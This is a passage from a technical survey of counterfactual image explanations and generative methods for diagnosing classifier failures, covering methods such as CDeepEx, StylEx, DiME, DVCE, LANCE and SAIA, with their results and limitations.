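Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, ask why the teacher chose one label, such as 4, and not another, such as 9. They first find a latent vector $z_0$ that the generator $G$ turns into a close copy of the image. They keep the remaining difference, $r = x - G(z_0)$, and add it to every image the generator makes during the search. The search looks for the nearest latent vector at which the two labels tie and every other label is less likely:

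$$z_e = \arg\min_z \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p_4 = \log p_9 \ge \log p_k + \varepsilon \;\text{ for every other digit } k$$

The teacher computes the probabilities for the image $G(z) + r$. (The paper prints $r$ with the opposite sign, which would double the copying error instead of removing it.) Adding $r$ makes the search start from exactly the original image. This avoids the loss of detail that affects DeepVID and other latent methods. The explanation is the difference between the final image and the original. For one image of a 4, the difference was ink across the gap at the top.

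The condition on the other digits mattered because xGEMs, an earlier method without it, often found an image that the classifier rated equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 but more likely to be a third digit.

A generator might also draw much the same 8 whatever the teacher had learned. To check this, Feghahati and colleagues trained a teacher on MNIST without any 8s, then added 8s until it recognised 30%, 60% and 99% of them. For each version, they used the same generator to make edits explaining why a digit was not an 8. The edits looked more like real 8s as the teacher's accuracy rose, so they depended on what it had learned.

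Another test of CDeepEx used a network trained on digits with a small grey square in the corner of every 8. The network recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s, and it labelled 77% of other digits "8" once they had the square. CDeepEx's edits added the square, while LIME and Grad-CAM failed to reveal it. The method probably works only if the generator's training data also contains the shortcut, because a generator that had seen only ordinary digits could hardly have drawn the square.

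Feghahati and colleagues applied CDeepEx to a network that sorted faces into blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men with 95% accuracy. CDeepEx changed the eyes more than the hair, so they concluded that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. They then lightened the eyes of a dark-haired woman by hand. The probability of "blonde" rose, as CDeepEx had predicted, but it stayed between about 0.04 and 0.08, and the probability of "dark-haired" stayed above 0.9. In log-odds, the rise covered at most a quarter of the distance to the decision boundary. The test shows that the network was sensitive to eye colour, but not that it ignored hair.

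### Training the generator with the classifier

CDeepEx runs a new search for every image. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a generator to make the edits directly. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), so it learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. It receives an encoded image and a requested teacher output, such as a probability of 0.7 for "smiling". Its loss combines a term based on the discriminator's output with the KL divergence between the requested probability and the one the teacher gives the edited image. Two further terms penalise unnecessary changes. One penalises differences from the original image when the request matches the teacher's current output, and the other penalises differences that remain after an edit is reversed.

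The generator can gradually change an image toward or away from a given classification. Moving chest X-rays toward "enlarged heart" made the heart bigger, which matches the meaning of the diagnosis. Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male. When the generator removed a smile, the apparent gender changed in 35% of cases, compared with 8% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The difference was smaller when it added a smile (12% compared with 7%), so someone who looked only at the added smiles could easily have missed the bias.

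*DISSECT* (2021) notes that this generator finds only one way to change the teacher's output. If both mouths and beards affect that output, the dial may change both together. StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021), is designed to separate such features. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose images depend on a long list of style values, many of which control a single visible feature. Lang and colleagues train the GAN together with an encoder and give the GAN the teacher's output for each image. They also penalise any difference between the teacher's outputs for the original image and its reconstruction.

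A search procedure called AttFind then finds the style values that affect the teacher's output. It starts with images that the teacher does not assign to the target class, raises and lowers each style value, and records the average change in that class's logit. It keeps the value with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which that value alone had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. For a single image, StylEx can show the few values that change the teacher's output most, either one at a time or together.

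The table shows how many of 1,000 images changed label after edits to at most ten style values.

| Teacher | Generator trained with the teacher | Ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

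Training the generator with the teacher made little difference for faces, because the important features are large and any good generator can produce them. It mattered a great deal for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy ones. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing the label of 94% of the images required editing 40 style values.

### Steering a diffusion model

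To edit a photograph with a diffusion model, a program adds enough noise to hide the details but not the layout, then removes it step by step while steering toward the target class. At noise level $t$, a steered step is

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma_t\big)$$

Without steering, the next image would come from a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$. The extra term shifts the mean in the direction that raises the teacher's probability for the target class $y$, and $s$ controls the size of the shift.

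The teacher usually hasn't trained on noisy images, so its gradient on them is unreliable. DiME, the method in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), avoids this problem by running the denoising to the end at every step and taking the teacher's gradient on the clean result. On a small set of celebrity faces, this changed the teacher's label for 97.9% of the images, compared with 19.7% using the gradient on the noisy images. DiME is slow because, with 60 noise levels, it runs the diffusion model about 60 + 59 + … + 1 times, or roughly 1,800 times, per explanation.

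A quicker way is to estimate the clean image in one step from the model's prediction of the noise, $\hat\varepsilon$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal, measured by variance, that remains at level $t$. FastDiME, a successor to DiME, does this. *FiRe* (2026) warns that errors in the estimate can make the teacher's gradients unstable.

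### Changes that nobody can see

A clean image doesn't guarantee a useful gradient, because changes too faint to see can change a classifier's answer. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose the target logit is roughly linear in these values, and changing one value across its full range changes the logit by 0.005 on average. Shifting every value by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the logit then adds 196,608 × 0.005 × 0.01, or about 9.8. This multiplies the odds of the target class by about 18,000, yet a person would probably notice no difference. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, satisfies the general objective very well because it has the target label and is extremely close to the original, but a person can't learn from it which visible features the teacher uses.

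Restricting the search to images a generator can produce helps, but it doesn't always make the changes visible. Farid and colleagues found that a gradient search in the latent space of an autoencoder still gave only imperceptible changes. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) saw hardly any visible change when they steered a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier.

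Adversarially robust classifiers are trained to classify images correctly despite adversarial changes, so faint patterns don't change their output much, and their gradients point toward visible features of the class. But they are less accurate. The robust network that Augustin and colleagues used classifies 57.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 87.8% for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. A robust classifier's counterfactuals also explain only that classifier's decisions, so they don't help much in understanding ConvNeXt's.

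Augustin and colleagues therefore combine the two in their method, DVCE. At each step they compute the teacher's gradient $v$ and the robust classifier's gradient $w$. If $w$ is within 30° of $v$, they follow $w$. Otherwise they project it onto the edge of a cone around $v$, which has the direction

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}$$

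where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. This direction still raises the teacher's score, but half a unit of it comes from another classifier. Since the teacher's own gradient produces little that people can see, much of the visible edit probably reflects the robust classifier's idea of the target class.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, provide good evidence of this. They made 300 edits for each of several teachers and asked other classifiers whether the results belonged to the target class. These are the results for ConvNeXt:

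| Classifier that judges the edits | Assigned to the target class, with projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (the teacher) | 95% | 83% |
| Swin, a vision transformer | 54% | 20% |
| A classifier trained on noisy images | 40% | 5% |
| AlexNet, an older network | 36% | 6% |
| The robust classifier | 28% | 1% |

Without the projection, most edits changed the teacher's decision but not those of other classifiers, which suggests that the edits were largely adversarial. Väth and colleagues then used a network with random weights as the teacher, so its gradients were meaningless. This network never assigned an edit to the target class, but the trained classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of its edits to that class with the projection and only 0% to 4% without it. Nearly all of these changes therefore came from the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit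 that the teacher doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove every image made for the random network, but it would keep the successful edits made for a trained teacher, to which the robust classifier also contributes.

### Other ways to keep the changes meaningful

Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, uses the diffusion model itself in place of the robust classifier. A diffusion model that accepts a class name predicts different noise with the name than without it, and the difference shows which changes the model associates with the class. LDCE compares this difference with the teacher's gradient in each small patch of the latent image, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle between them is too large. This filter can block changes but doesn't add the diffusion model's class information to the gradient, which makes it easier to attribute the edit to the teacher. However, if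 a teacher recognises a disease by a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and the diffusion model doesn't associate the label with the disease, the filter may well remove the change that would have exposed the shortcut.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) also doesn't need a robust classifier. It first finds inputs that make Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, reproduce the photograph. It then swaps the class name in the photograph's caption, such as "dog" for "cat", and adjusts Stable Diffusion's inputs to raise the teacher's confidence in the new class while keeping the background similar. The swap makes the search easier, but it also means that Stable Diffusion has already drawn a cat before the teacher has any influence. Comparing the image after the swap with the final one would help show what the teacher added.

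Several recent methods are designed to keep edits from spreading across the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only in a region chosen in advance. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the teacher's gradients to choose and update the region during denoising, and needs no extra training. *CLEAR* (2026) also aims to preserve the rest of the image, using a flow model, which is related to diffusion models. A fixed region makes the result easier to interpret because nothing outside it can have changed the label. But if the user leaves the background out of the region, the edits can't reveal that the teacher relies on it.

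*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets users switch named concepts on and off while a diffusion model generates the image. On celebrity faces, the method changed the predicted label at least as often as methods that need a separate classifier for noisy images, and its edits stayed closer to the original. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) aims to make counterfactuals practical for foundation models (large general-purpose networks).

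### Validity, closeness and realism

Researchers usually measure validity by the flip rate, the share of edited images that the teacher gives the target label. They can measure closeness by the total change in pixel values, but large differences in pixels may look small to a person. Väth and colleagues prefer LPIPS, which compares a trained network's internal responses to the two images. For faces, researchers often check whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person. The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower for more realistic images.

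These measures can mislead on their own. DiVE, a VAE-based method, kept the person recognisable in 97.3% of its smile edits, but Jeanneret and colleagues found that it changed the teacher's label for only 44.6% of the faces. When they let it run longer, it changed the label for 92.0% but kept only 73.4% recognisable. DiME was clearly better, changing the label for 97.6% and keeping 98.3% recognisable. Comparing DiME with DiVE's original run on recognisability alone would have hidden this difference.

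An edited image can also look realistic just because little was changed. Augustin and colleagues therefore evaluated DVCE by editing images from one half of the classes into classes from the other half, and comparing the results with real images of the target classes. DVCE's results were closer to the real images, with a distance of 17.6 compared with 27.9 for another method, Blended Diffusion. But in a small study, people judged more of Blended Diffusion's images realistic, probably because they accepted any natural-looking picture, whether or not it showed the target class.

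Väth and colleagues tested the edited images on other classifiers. This helps detect adversarial changes, but agreement between the classifiers isn't always desirable. If the teacher has learned a shortcut that the others have not, an accurate counterfactual should change only the teacher's decision. If they were all trained on the same data, they may share the shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence that the edit shows the right object.

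### Did the teacher use what changed?

One of DVCE's edits toward "bee" added flowers but no bees, according to Machine Learning for Science, a website on which the method's developers describe their work. The teacher labelled the edited image "bee", so it certainly can give that label to an image with no bee in it, however the generator made the image. It is very plausible that the flowers caused the label, because many of the training photographs of bees contained flowers. But the edit alone doesn't prove this, since it may also have changed the colours or added a faint pattern that no one noticed.

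Correlated features are a problem for edited images, as they are for latent neighbours. A generator may add make-up along with a smile, even if the teacher ignores make-up. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that bias in a GAN's training data carries over to its edits. Scoring methods by how few attributes they change does not solve this because, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out, a method that correctly exposes several shortcuts would score worse than one that only ever edits the main feature.

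They propose a different score, the correlation difference:

$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \big|\, c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \,\big|$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the data set's labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that the method makes to them. DiME and DiVE scored almost the same, 2.30 and 2.36, where lower is better. But the teacher affects this score only indirectly. If smiles and make-up are correlated in the data, a method gets the best score by changing them together, even for a teacher that ignores make-up. The score therefore measures how well the edits match correlations in the data, which may differ from what the teacher learned.

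A more direct test is to undo parts of the edit and run the teacher again. Suppose that an edit raises the probability of "smiling" from 0.10 to 0.95, and that it visibly changes the mouth and adds a beard. Here are invented results for three teachers:

| Part of the edit that remains | Teacher A | Teacher B | Teacher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mouth only | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
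| Beard only | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Only the faint changes elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Suppose an edit to a face changes both the mouth and the beard, and the classifier's decision changes too. The classifier may respond only to the mouth, with the beard a side effect of the generator. It may use both features, or it may respond to some other change that people can't see. The same pair of images fits all three explanations, so the user has to test the mouth and beard separately. StylEx makes this easy when each of its style values controls only one feature. With other methods, the user has to copy regions back from the original image and blend the edges.

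It also helps to run the generator without steering. When Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to faces and removed it with no guidance from the teacher, the label still changed for 8.6% of them. If an image's label changes without steering, the same change after a steered edit is only weak evidence that the edited features caused it.

DiG-IN's caption swap creates a related risk. If the target is "bee", the swap would probably draw a bee immediately, and the teacher would presumably classify the image as "bee". The user would see a sensible edit but not learn that flowers alone might have been enough to change the teacher's decision.

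### A counterfactual and a linear student for the same mistake

For a misclassified image, the natural target is the true label, because the edit then shows what would have corrected the mistake. If the teacher classifies a 4 as a 9 and the smallest successful edit widens the gap at the top, the original was probably ambiguous. If the edit brightens a corner of the background, the teacher has probably learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. Feghahati and colleagues caution that a sensible edit doesn't prove the teacher is reliable, because irrelevant edits that nobody generated might also change the label.

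A linear student gives a weight for every pixel, so it predicts the effect of many possible edits, including ones that don't change the label. It needs only the teacher's outputs, whereas CDeepEx and the diffusion methods also need the teacher's gradients. But the student's predictions may be wrong, especially for images far from the neighbours it was trained on. If the teacher is 98% confident in a wrong label, the decision boundary may be well outside the region those neighbours cover. A counterfactual search can reach that boundary, and running the teacher on the edited image confirms the result. However, the search finds only one way to change the label, and it doesn't give weights for the features it changes.

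Student models and edited images can check each other. In the simplified morph from a 4 to a 9, the teacher's score for 9 over 4 was $8A - 4$, where $A$ is a pixel in the gap. The student had learned $4A + 4B - 4$, which gives half the credit to an irrelevant pixel $B$ beside the tail. If both pixels are at 0.6 in an image of a 4, teacher and student both score it 0.8 and call it a 9. A generator that can change the pixels separately would lower $A$ to 0.5 and leave $B$ unchanged, which brings the teacher's score to 0. The student still scores the edited image 0.4, so the counterfactual reveals the student's mistake.

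If the generator can only change the two pixels together, the nearest counterfactual lowers both to 0.5. The student's score is then also 0, and a user would conclude from either explanation that the tail mattered. A second generated image of the same kind wouldn't help, but restoring $B$ to 0.6 by hand would, because the teacher's score would stay at 0.

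## How can generated images reveal errors that recur across many pictures?

A counterfactual image can show that the teacher would not have labelled one particular fly "bee" without the flower under it. Before deciding whether to repair the teacher, an analyst also needs to know whether it makes this mistake with flies on flowers in general. Ordinary test sets are often too small to show this. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, and only a few of them may show a fly on a flower. A text-to-image model can generate thousands of such pictures.

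### From single errors to a description

Researchers usually generate many images of a known class, collect the ones the teacher misclassifies, and describe what those images have in common. They then test the description by generating new images from it, and look for the same errors in real photographs. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) followed all of these steps in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, using Imagen to generate images from text and Flamingo to write captions for images.

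They began with plain prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The teacher, a ResNet-50, classified the results. An image counted as an error only if the teacher's top three labels included neither the right class nor a close relative of it. Wiles and colleagues grouped the errors by wrong label and visual similarity, captioned them with Flamingo, and used the captions as new prompts. A caption $z$ describes a recurring failure of the teacher $f$ on class $y$ if

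$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) \;>\; P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big)$$

The left side is the error rate on images generated from the caption, and the right side is the error rate with the plain prompt. The new images are needed because any handful of misclassified pictures will have something in common by chance. Wiles and colleagues then shortened each caption by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives. A description of a sharply focused fly on a yellow flower against a blurred green background became "it is on a flower".

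| Class and added sentence | Wrong label | Rate of that label, plain prompt | Rate with the sentence | All errors, plain prompt | All errors with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0.93% | 6.31% |

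The crayfish error became more than 3,000 times as common, but it was still rare. Wiles and colleagues generated images until 20 had received the wrong label they were looking for, which took 9.1 million images of Persian cats with the plain prompt. The generated images were also much easier to classify than photographs. On ImageNet's test images, the error rates for the three classes were 16%, 8% and 18%. The error rates on generated images are therefore useful for comparing prompts but not for predicting how often the teacher will fail in use.

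The automatic search can also miss a description that produces errors more often. The teacher labelled 0.016% of images of Persian cats in snow as "snow leopard", five times the rate for the green background that the search had found.

The results depend heavily on the captions. *Symbal* (2026) looks for systematic errors in captions written by models. If a captioning model tends to mention flowers whenever it describes an insect, flowers will appear in the description of almost any insect error. Generating new images gives some protection, because adding flowers shouldn't raise the error rate if they are irrelevant. *HiBug2* (2025) uses tags such as "standing" or "lying down" instead of free captions, and looks for groups of images with many errors. It criticises earlier methods for getting their list of attributes from human experts or from overly simple prompts to a language model.

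### Editing one attribute at a time

Two images generated from different prompts usually differ in many ways besides the one the analyst is studying. Editing an existing image keeps more of it fixed.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, edited images from a StyleGAN2 generator. The user supplies a list of attributes, such as "bangs" or "lipstick". CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image, helps translate each attribute into a direction $d_i$ among the generator's style values $s$. The edited image is

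$$\hat{x} = G\Big(s + \sum_i w_i\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\Big)$$

A gradient search adjusts the strengths $w_i$ to change the teacher's prediction. Two penalties discourage the search from altering the overall structure of the image or the attribute the teacher is supposed to recognise. Repeating the search over many images, one attribute at a time, gives the average change in the teacher's output for each attribute.

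To test the method, Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on 10,000 images of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without them, and only 100 of each other combination. As expected, bangs had the largest effect of any attribute. For an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier, green eyes and vertical pupils had large effects. Sensitivity to vertical pupils is hardly a fault, since they are good evidence of a cat. The method measures how sensitive a classifier is to each attribute, but the user has to decide which sensitivities are mistakes.

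The user also has to think of the right attribute in advance. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (2024) instead learns edits that make the teacher fail, then uses CLIP to match them to a long list of candidate names.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real test photographs. One model captions each photograph, and a language model changes a single aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture (such as a painting instead of a photograph). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match. The study used 15 ImageNet classes known to lead classifiers to rely on context.

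| Teacher | Accuracy on original photographs | After reconstruction without an edit | After LANCE's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The control in the middle column shows that passing a photograph through Stable Diffusion did almost no harm by itself, so the drop in the last column comes from the edits. Background edits had the largest effect on average. Grouping similar edits revealed recurring errors within a class. For example, ResNet-50 was much less likely to recognise a dog sled when an edit changed the huskies pulling it to another breed.

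### The plate in the grass

A prompt can change more of an image than the analyst intended. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of a plate in the grass, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates. Most plates in ImageNet have food on them, but nearly all the generated ones were empty. The missing food may therefore have contributed to the low accuracy, which an analyst could easily have attributed to the grass alone.

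Vendrow and colleagues solved this by teaching Stable Diffusion a new "word" for each ImageNet class. The method, called textual inversion, adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, not the generator's weights, until prompts containing the word produce images like the class's training photographs. In images generated with the new word for "plate", the classifier recognised 90% of ordinary plates and 75% of plates in the grass, but only 6% of empty plates. They then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that emptiness was the problem.

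The same generator can test a classifier in many settings. Vendrow and colleagues made a benchmark of 23 conditions, including snow, dusk, the colour red and pencil sketches. Among the many classifiers compared, those with higher accuracy on ordinary images also tended to do better with changed backgrounds, but the benefit was smaller for changes in lighting. Training a more accurate classifier may therefore fix some recurring errors and leave others.

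### When the generator draws the wrong object

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the teacher may be right and the generator wrong. If the prompt asks for a crayfish but the generator draws a lobster, the program counts the teacher's correct label, "lobster", as an error.

Suppose that a generator makes 100 images of crayfish, that the teacher gives 20 of them another label, and that 8 of the 100 don't show a crayfish. The apparent error rate is 20%, but only 92 images are valid. If all 8 invalid images are among the 20 apparent errors, 12 errors are real, and the true rate is 12/92, or about 13%. If none of them are, it is 20/92, or about 22%. With $n$ images, $m$ invalid ones and $e$ apparent errors, the true rate $r$ satisfies

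$$\frac{e-m}{n-m} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{e}{n-m}$$

as long as $e$ is at least $m$. The truth is probably near the lower end. To reach 22%, the teacher would have to label all eight wrong drawings "crayfish", which a good classifier is unlikely to do. A person can find out by looking at just the 20 apparent errors.

The problem gets worse as the teacher gets better. With 5 apparent errors and 8 invalid images, the lower limit is zero, and the generator could be responsible for every error. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of their generated images, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 3.95% showed the wrong object. In 1.45% of the images, the object wasn't even closely related to the right one. Both rates are higher than the error rates in their table for plain prompts, 0.11% to 0.93%. The generator presumably drew cats, flies and crayfish more reliably than the average class, but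 for other classes it could be responsible for much of the apparent failure.

Some of the other findings look doubtful for this reason. The teacher labelled 42% of generated feather boas "Maltese dog" when the description was "white and fluffy", and 75% of envelopes "ping-pong ball" when they were white with a red dot. Blaming the teacher would be premature without looking at these pictures.

LANCE's results need a similar correction, because some edits remove the labelled object. One edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture whose correct label was "space bar". In a study of 50 edited images, 15 people judged the original label still plausible in 95% of their answers. If the other 5% is typical of the whole set, and the teacher would otherwise have recognised those images at its usual rate, labels that no longer fit could account for about 4 points of each drop for the three ordinary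 ImageNet classifiers. That would be most of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and all of ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop. The reconstruction control doesn't help here, because a reconstruction has no edit that could remove the object.

Searching for failures makes invalid images more likely. The generators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) repeatedly alter latent vectors to lower the score

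$$\text{confidence in the expected class} \;-\; \text{highest confidence in any other class}$$

and stop when it becomes negative. Turning a 4 into a genuine 9 achieves this just as well as finding a 4 that the teacher misreads.

The generator's mistakes also follow patterns. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more than 247,000 groups of errors in one version of Stable Diffusion and linked them to concepts that were scarce in its training data. This is a problem because analysts most want to test the teacher on unusual combinations, which are often scarce in both models' training data. If the generator regularly fails to draw an object in a certain setting, the captions will describe that setting and new images will confirm the pattern, even though the fault is in the generator.

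### Checking the images

People can check whether an image shows the right object, but this takes far more effort than generating it. The 2024 benchmark needed 364 participants so that two people could judge each misclassified image. It also excluded images on which the two disagreed, although an ambiguous image may be exactly where a classifier's behaviour is hardest to judge. *DiffGAN* (2024) reduced the work by having experts check a sample and estimating the share of valid images from it. Generating images is cheap by comparison. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) paid $310.40 for 3,880 images to test suspected false correlations in vision-language models, or eight cents each. (At that price, the 9.1 million Persian cats would have cost $728,000, so very rare errors are expensive to study in any case.)

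Edited images can be valid on average but less reliable for particular objects. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which also edits images through their captions, only 1 of 300 edited images in a classification test no longer matched its original label. For driving scenes, people judged that the edits had preserved pedestrians in 11 of 13 usable answers (84.6%). That is a small sample, but losing even a few pedestrians matters when testing whether a car can detect them.

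Filtering generated images automatically takes very little effort. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard images that didn't match the class name or the requested condition well enough, and crowd workers confirmed that the remaining images were better. The filter kept 80% of the images of objects in the grass but only 30% of those that combined an object with a person. It may also discard valid images that look unusual. Vendrow and colleagues set the class-name threshold at a level that a fifth of ImageNet's own photographs would fail, and those photographs are probably harder than average for the teacher too.

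Real photographs are the best evidence because they remove the generator from the comparison. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 photographs for each of four searches. The classifier labelled two flies "bee" when the search specified a flower and none when it didn't. It labelled four crayfish "chainlink fence" when the search specified a net and none when it didn't. These counts are small. If flowers made no difference, both "bee" errors would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time, and if nets made no difference, all four "chainlink fence" errors would fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time.

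They also tested 36 further pairs of true and wrong labels, using up to 100 photographs per search and five ResNet-50s. The expected mistake occurred in only six pairs. In the clearest case, the networks labelled robins "hummingbird" in 1.1% of ordinary photographs and 10.3% of photographs of robins in flight. Wiles and colleagues suggest that they had too few photographs to reveal the other errors. This is reasonable for rare errors, since finding none in 100 photographs only rules out rates above about 3%. But it can't explain the missing errors for feather boas and envelopes, which should have numbered in the dozens at the rates seen in generated images. Either the searches returned different sorts of objects or those failures didn't carry over to real photographs.

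Running other classifiers on the same images takes less work, but the results can be ambiguous. Wiles and colleagues made a set of 12,332 images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and a second ResNet-50 with different random starting weights got 78% of them wrong. This could mean that the two networks share a weakness, or that many of the images show the wrong object. Disagreement between classifiers is more informative. The ResNet-50 labelled 0.72% of the generated flies on flowers "bee", while a better classifier, ViT-B/8, gave that label to only 0.0027%. If the generator had often drawn bees by mistake, ViT-B/8 would have labelled those "bee" as well. The ResNet-50's error is therefore almost certainly real, although ViT-B/8 also mistook flies for bees more often when there was a flower.

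### Automating the investigation

Newer systems let a language model choose the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposes an attribute that the teacher may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and states a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for images that should get high or low scores if the conclusion is right. If the teacher's scores for the two groups don't differ as predicted, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again, usually for two to four rounds.

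Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that responds strongly only when the bird is on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of agents that didn't check their own conclusions. A language model that compared the descriptions with the true dependencies also preferred SAIA's, though only about 60% of the time. SAIA had more trouble with models that depended on two attributes. When a model required both, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, but when either was enough, it found both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

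SAIA tested widely used models and reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks would be worrying in a self-driving car. But the evidence comes from generated images, and a generator may well draw pedestrians larger or more clearly when the prompt mentions a crosswalk. Photographs of the same people on and off a crosswalk would show whether the crosswalk itself affects detection.

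*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) focuses on finding individual failures efficiently. Its method, HyNeA, adds a small trainable network to a frozen diffusion model and adjusts that network separately for each image until the teacher makes the desired mistake. The researchers report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier methods in about the same time. An analyst would still have to work out what the failures have in common.

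Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, instead starts from a list of factors, such as position, size and orientation, and varies them according to a statistical plan. For each factor $j$, the method calculates

$$F_j = \frac{\text{variation in loss between the factor's levels}}{\text{variation in loss within each level}}$$

which should be near 1 if the factor doesn't matter. Sarkar trained a classifier of simple shapes on data in which horizontal position gave away the shape and most orientations were missing. The test flagged both faults, with $F$ values of 2.1 for position and 45.9 for orientation.

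The same calculation can reveal that a generator changes two things at once. When Sarkar made the "style" setting also alter an object's size, $F$ for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1. Detecting this rise required a comparison with a perfect generator, which users of a diffusion model don't have. Sarkar used only computer-drawn shapes and scenes, and notes that diffusion models separate such factors less cleanly.

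### Does retraining on generated failures help?

An analyst who has found a recurring error can try to correct it by adding generated examples of it to the training data. Luo and colleagues did this for two face classifiers and tested them on both real photographs from CelebA and newly edited images.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Edited images that failed to change its prediction |
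|---|---|---|
| Perceived age, before retraining | 86.10% | 9.04% |
| Perceived age, after | 86.29% | 95.65% |
| Big lips, before retraining | 74.36% | 5.93% |
| Big lips, after | 75.39% | 88.91% |

The classifiers became very resistant to the edits but barely improved on real faces. After retraining, the age classifier got about 2 more photographs right in every 1,000, and the lips classifier about 10 more. One reason may be that the label for each edited image was the classifier's own prediction for the unedited image, which teaches the classifier to keep its answer even if it was wrong. Some edits also changed the correct label. In a study of Luo and colleagues' edited images, people agreed 88% to 94% of the time that the true label had stayed the same, so the classifiers may have become more resistant partly by ignoring real changes.

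The accuracy of Sarkar's classifier rose much more, from 49.9% to 79.0%, after training on images chosen to correct the two faults. But the same number of images drawn at random from a balanced set raised it to 82.4%, so the diagnosis, though it explained the failure, wasn't needed to repair it. Adding a penalty for responding to the irrelevant factors lowered accuracy to 75.1%. In a related experiment on outlining objects, the penalty made the network depend less on the background but much more on camera angle.

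*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback on counterfactual images to correct a classifier. The method outperformed other correction methods on five data sets without prior knowledge of the false correlation.

Repairs to a classifier are hard to test well with current models, because a known shortcut may no longer cause many errors. Fireboats in ImageNet often appear with jets of water, which a classifier could use to tell them from lifeboats. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a foundation model's features separated the two with at least 99.6% accuracy, which left little to repair. The experimenters had to create the problem by removing fireboats without jets and lifeboats with jets from the training images.

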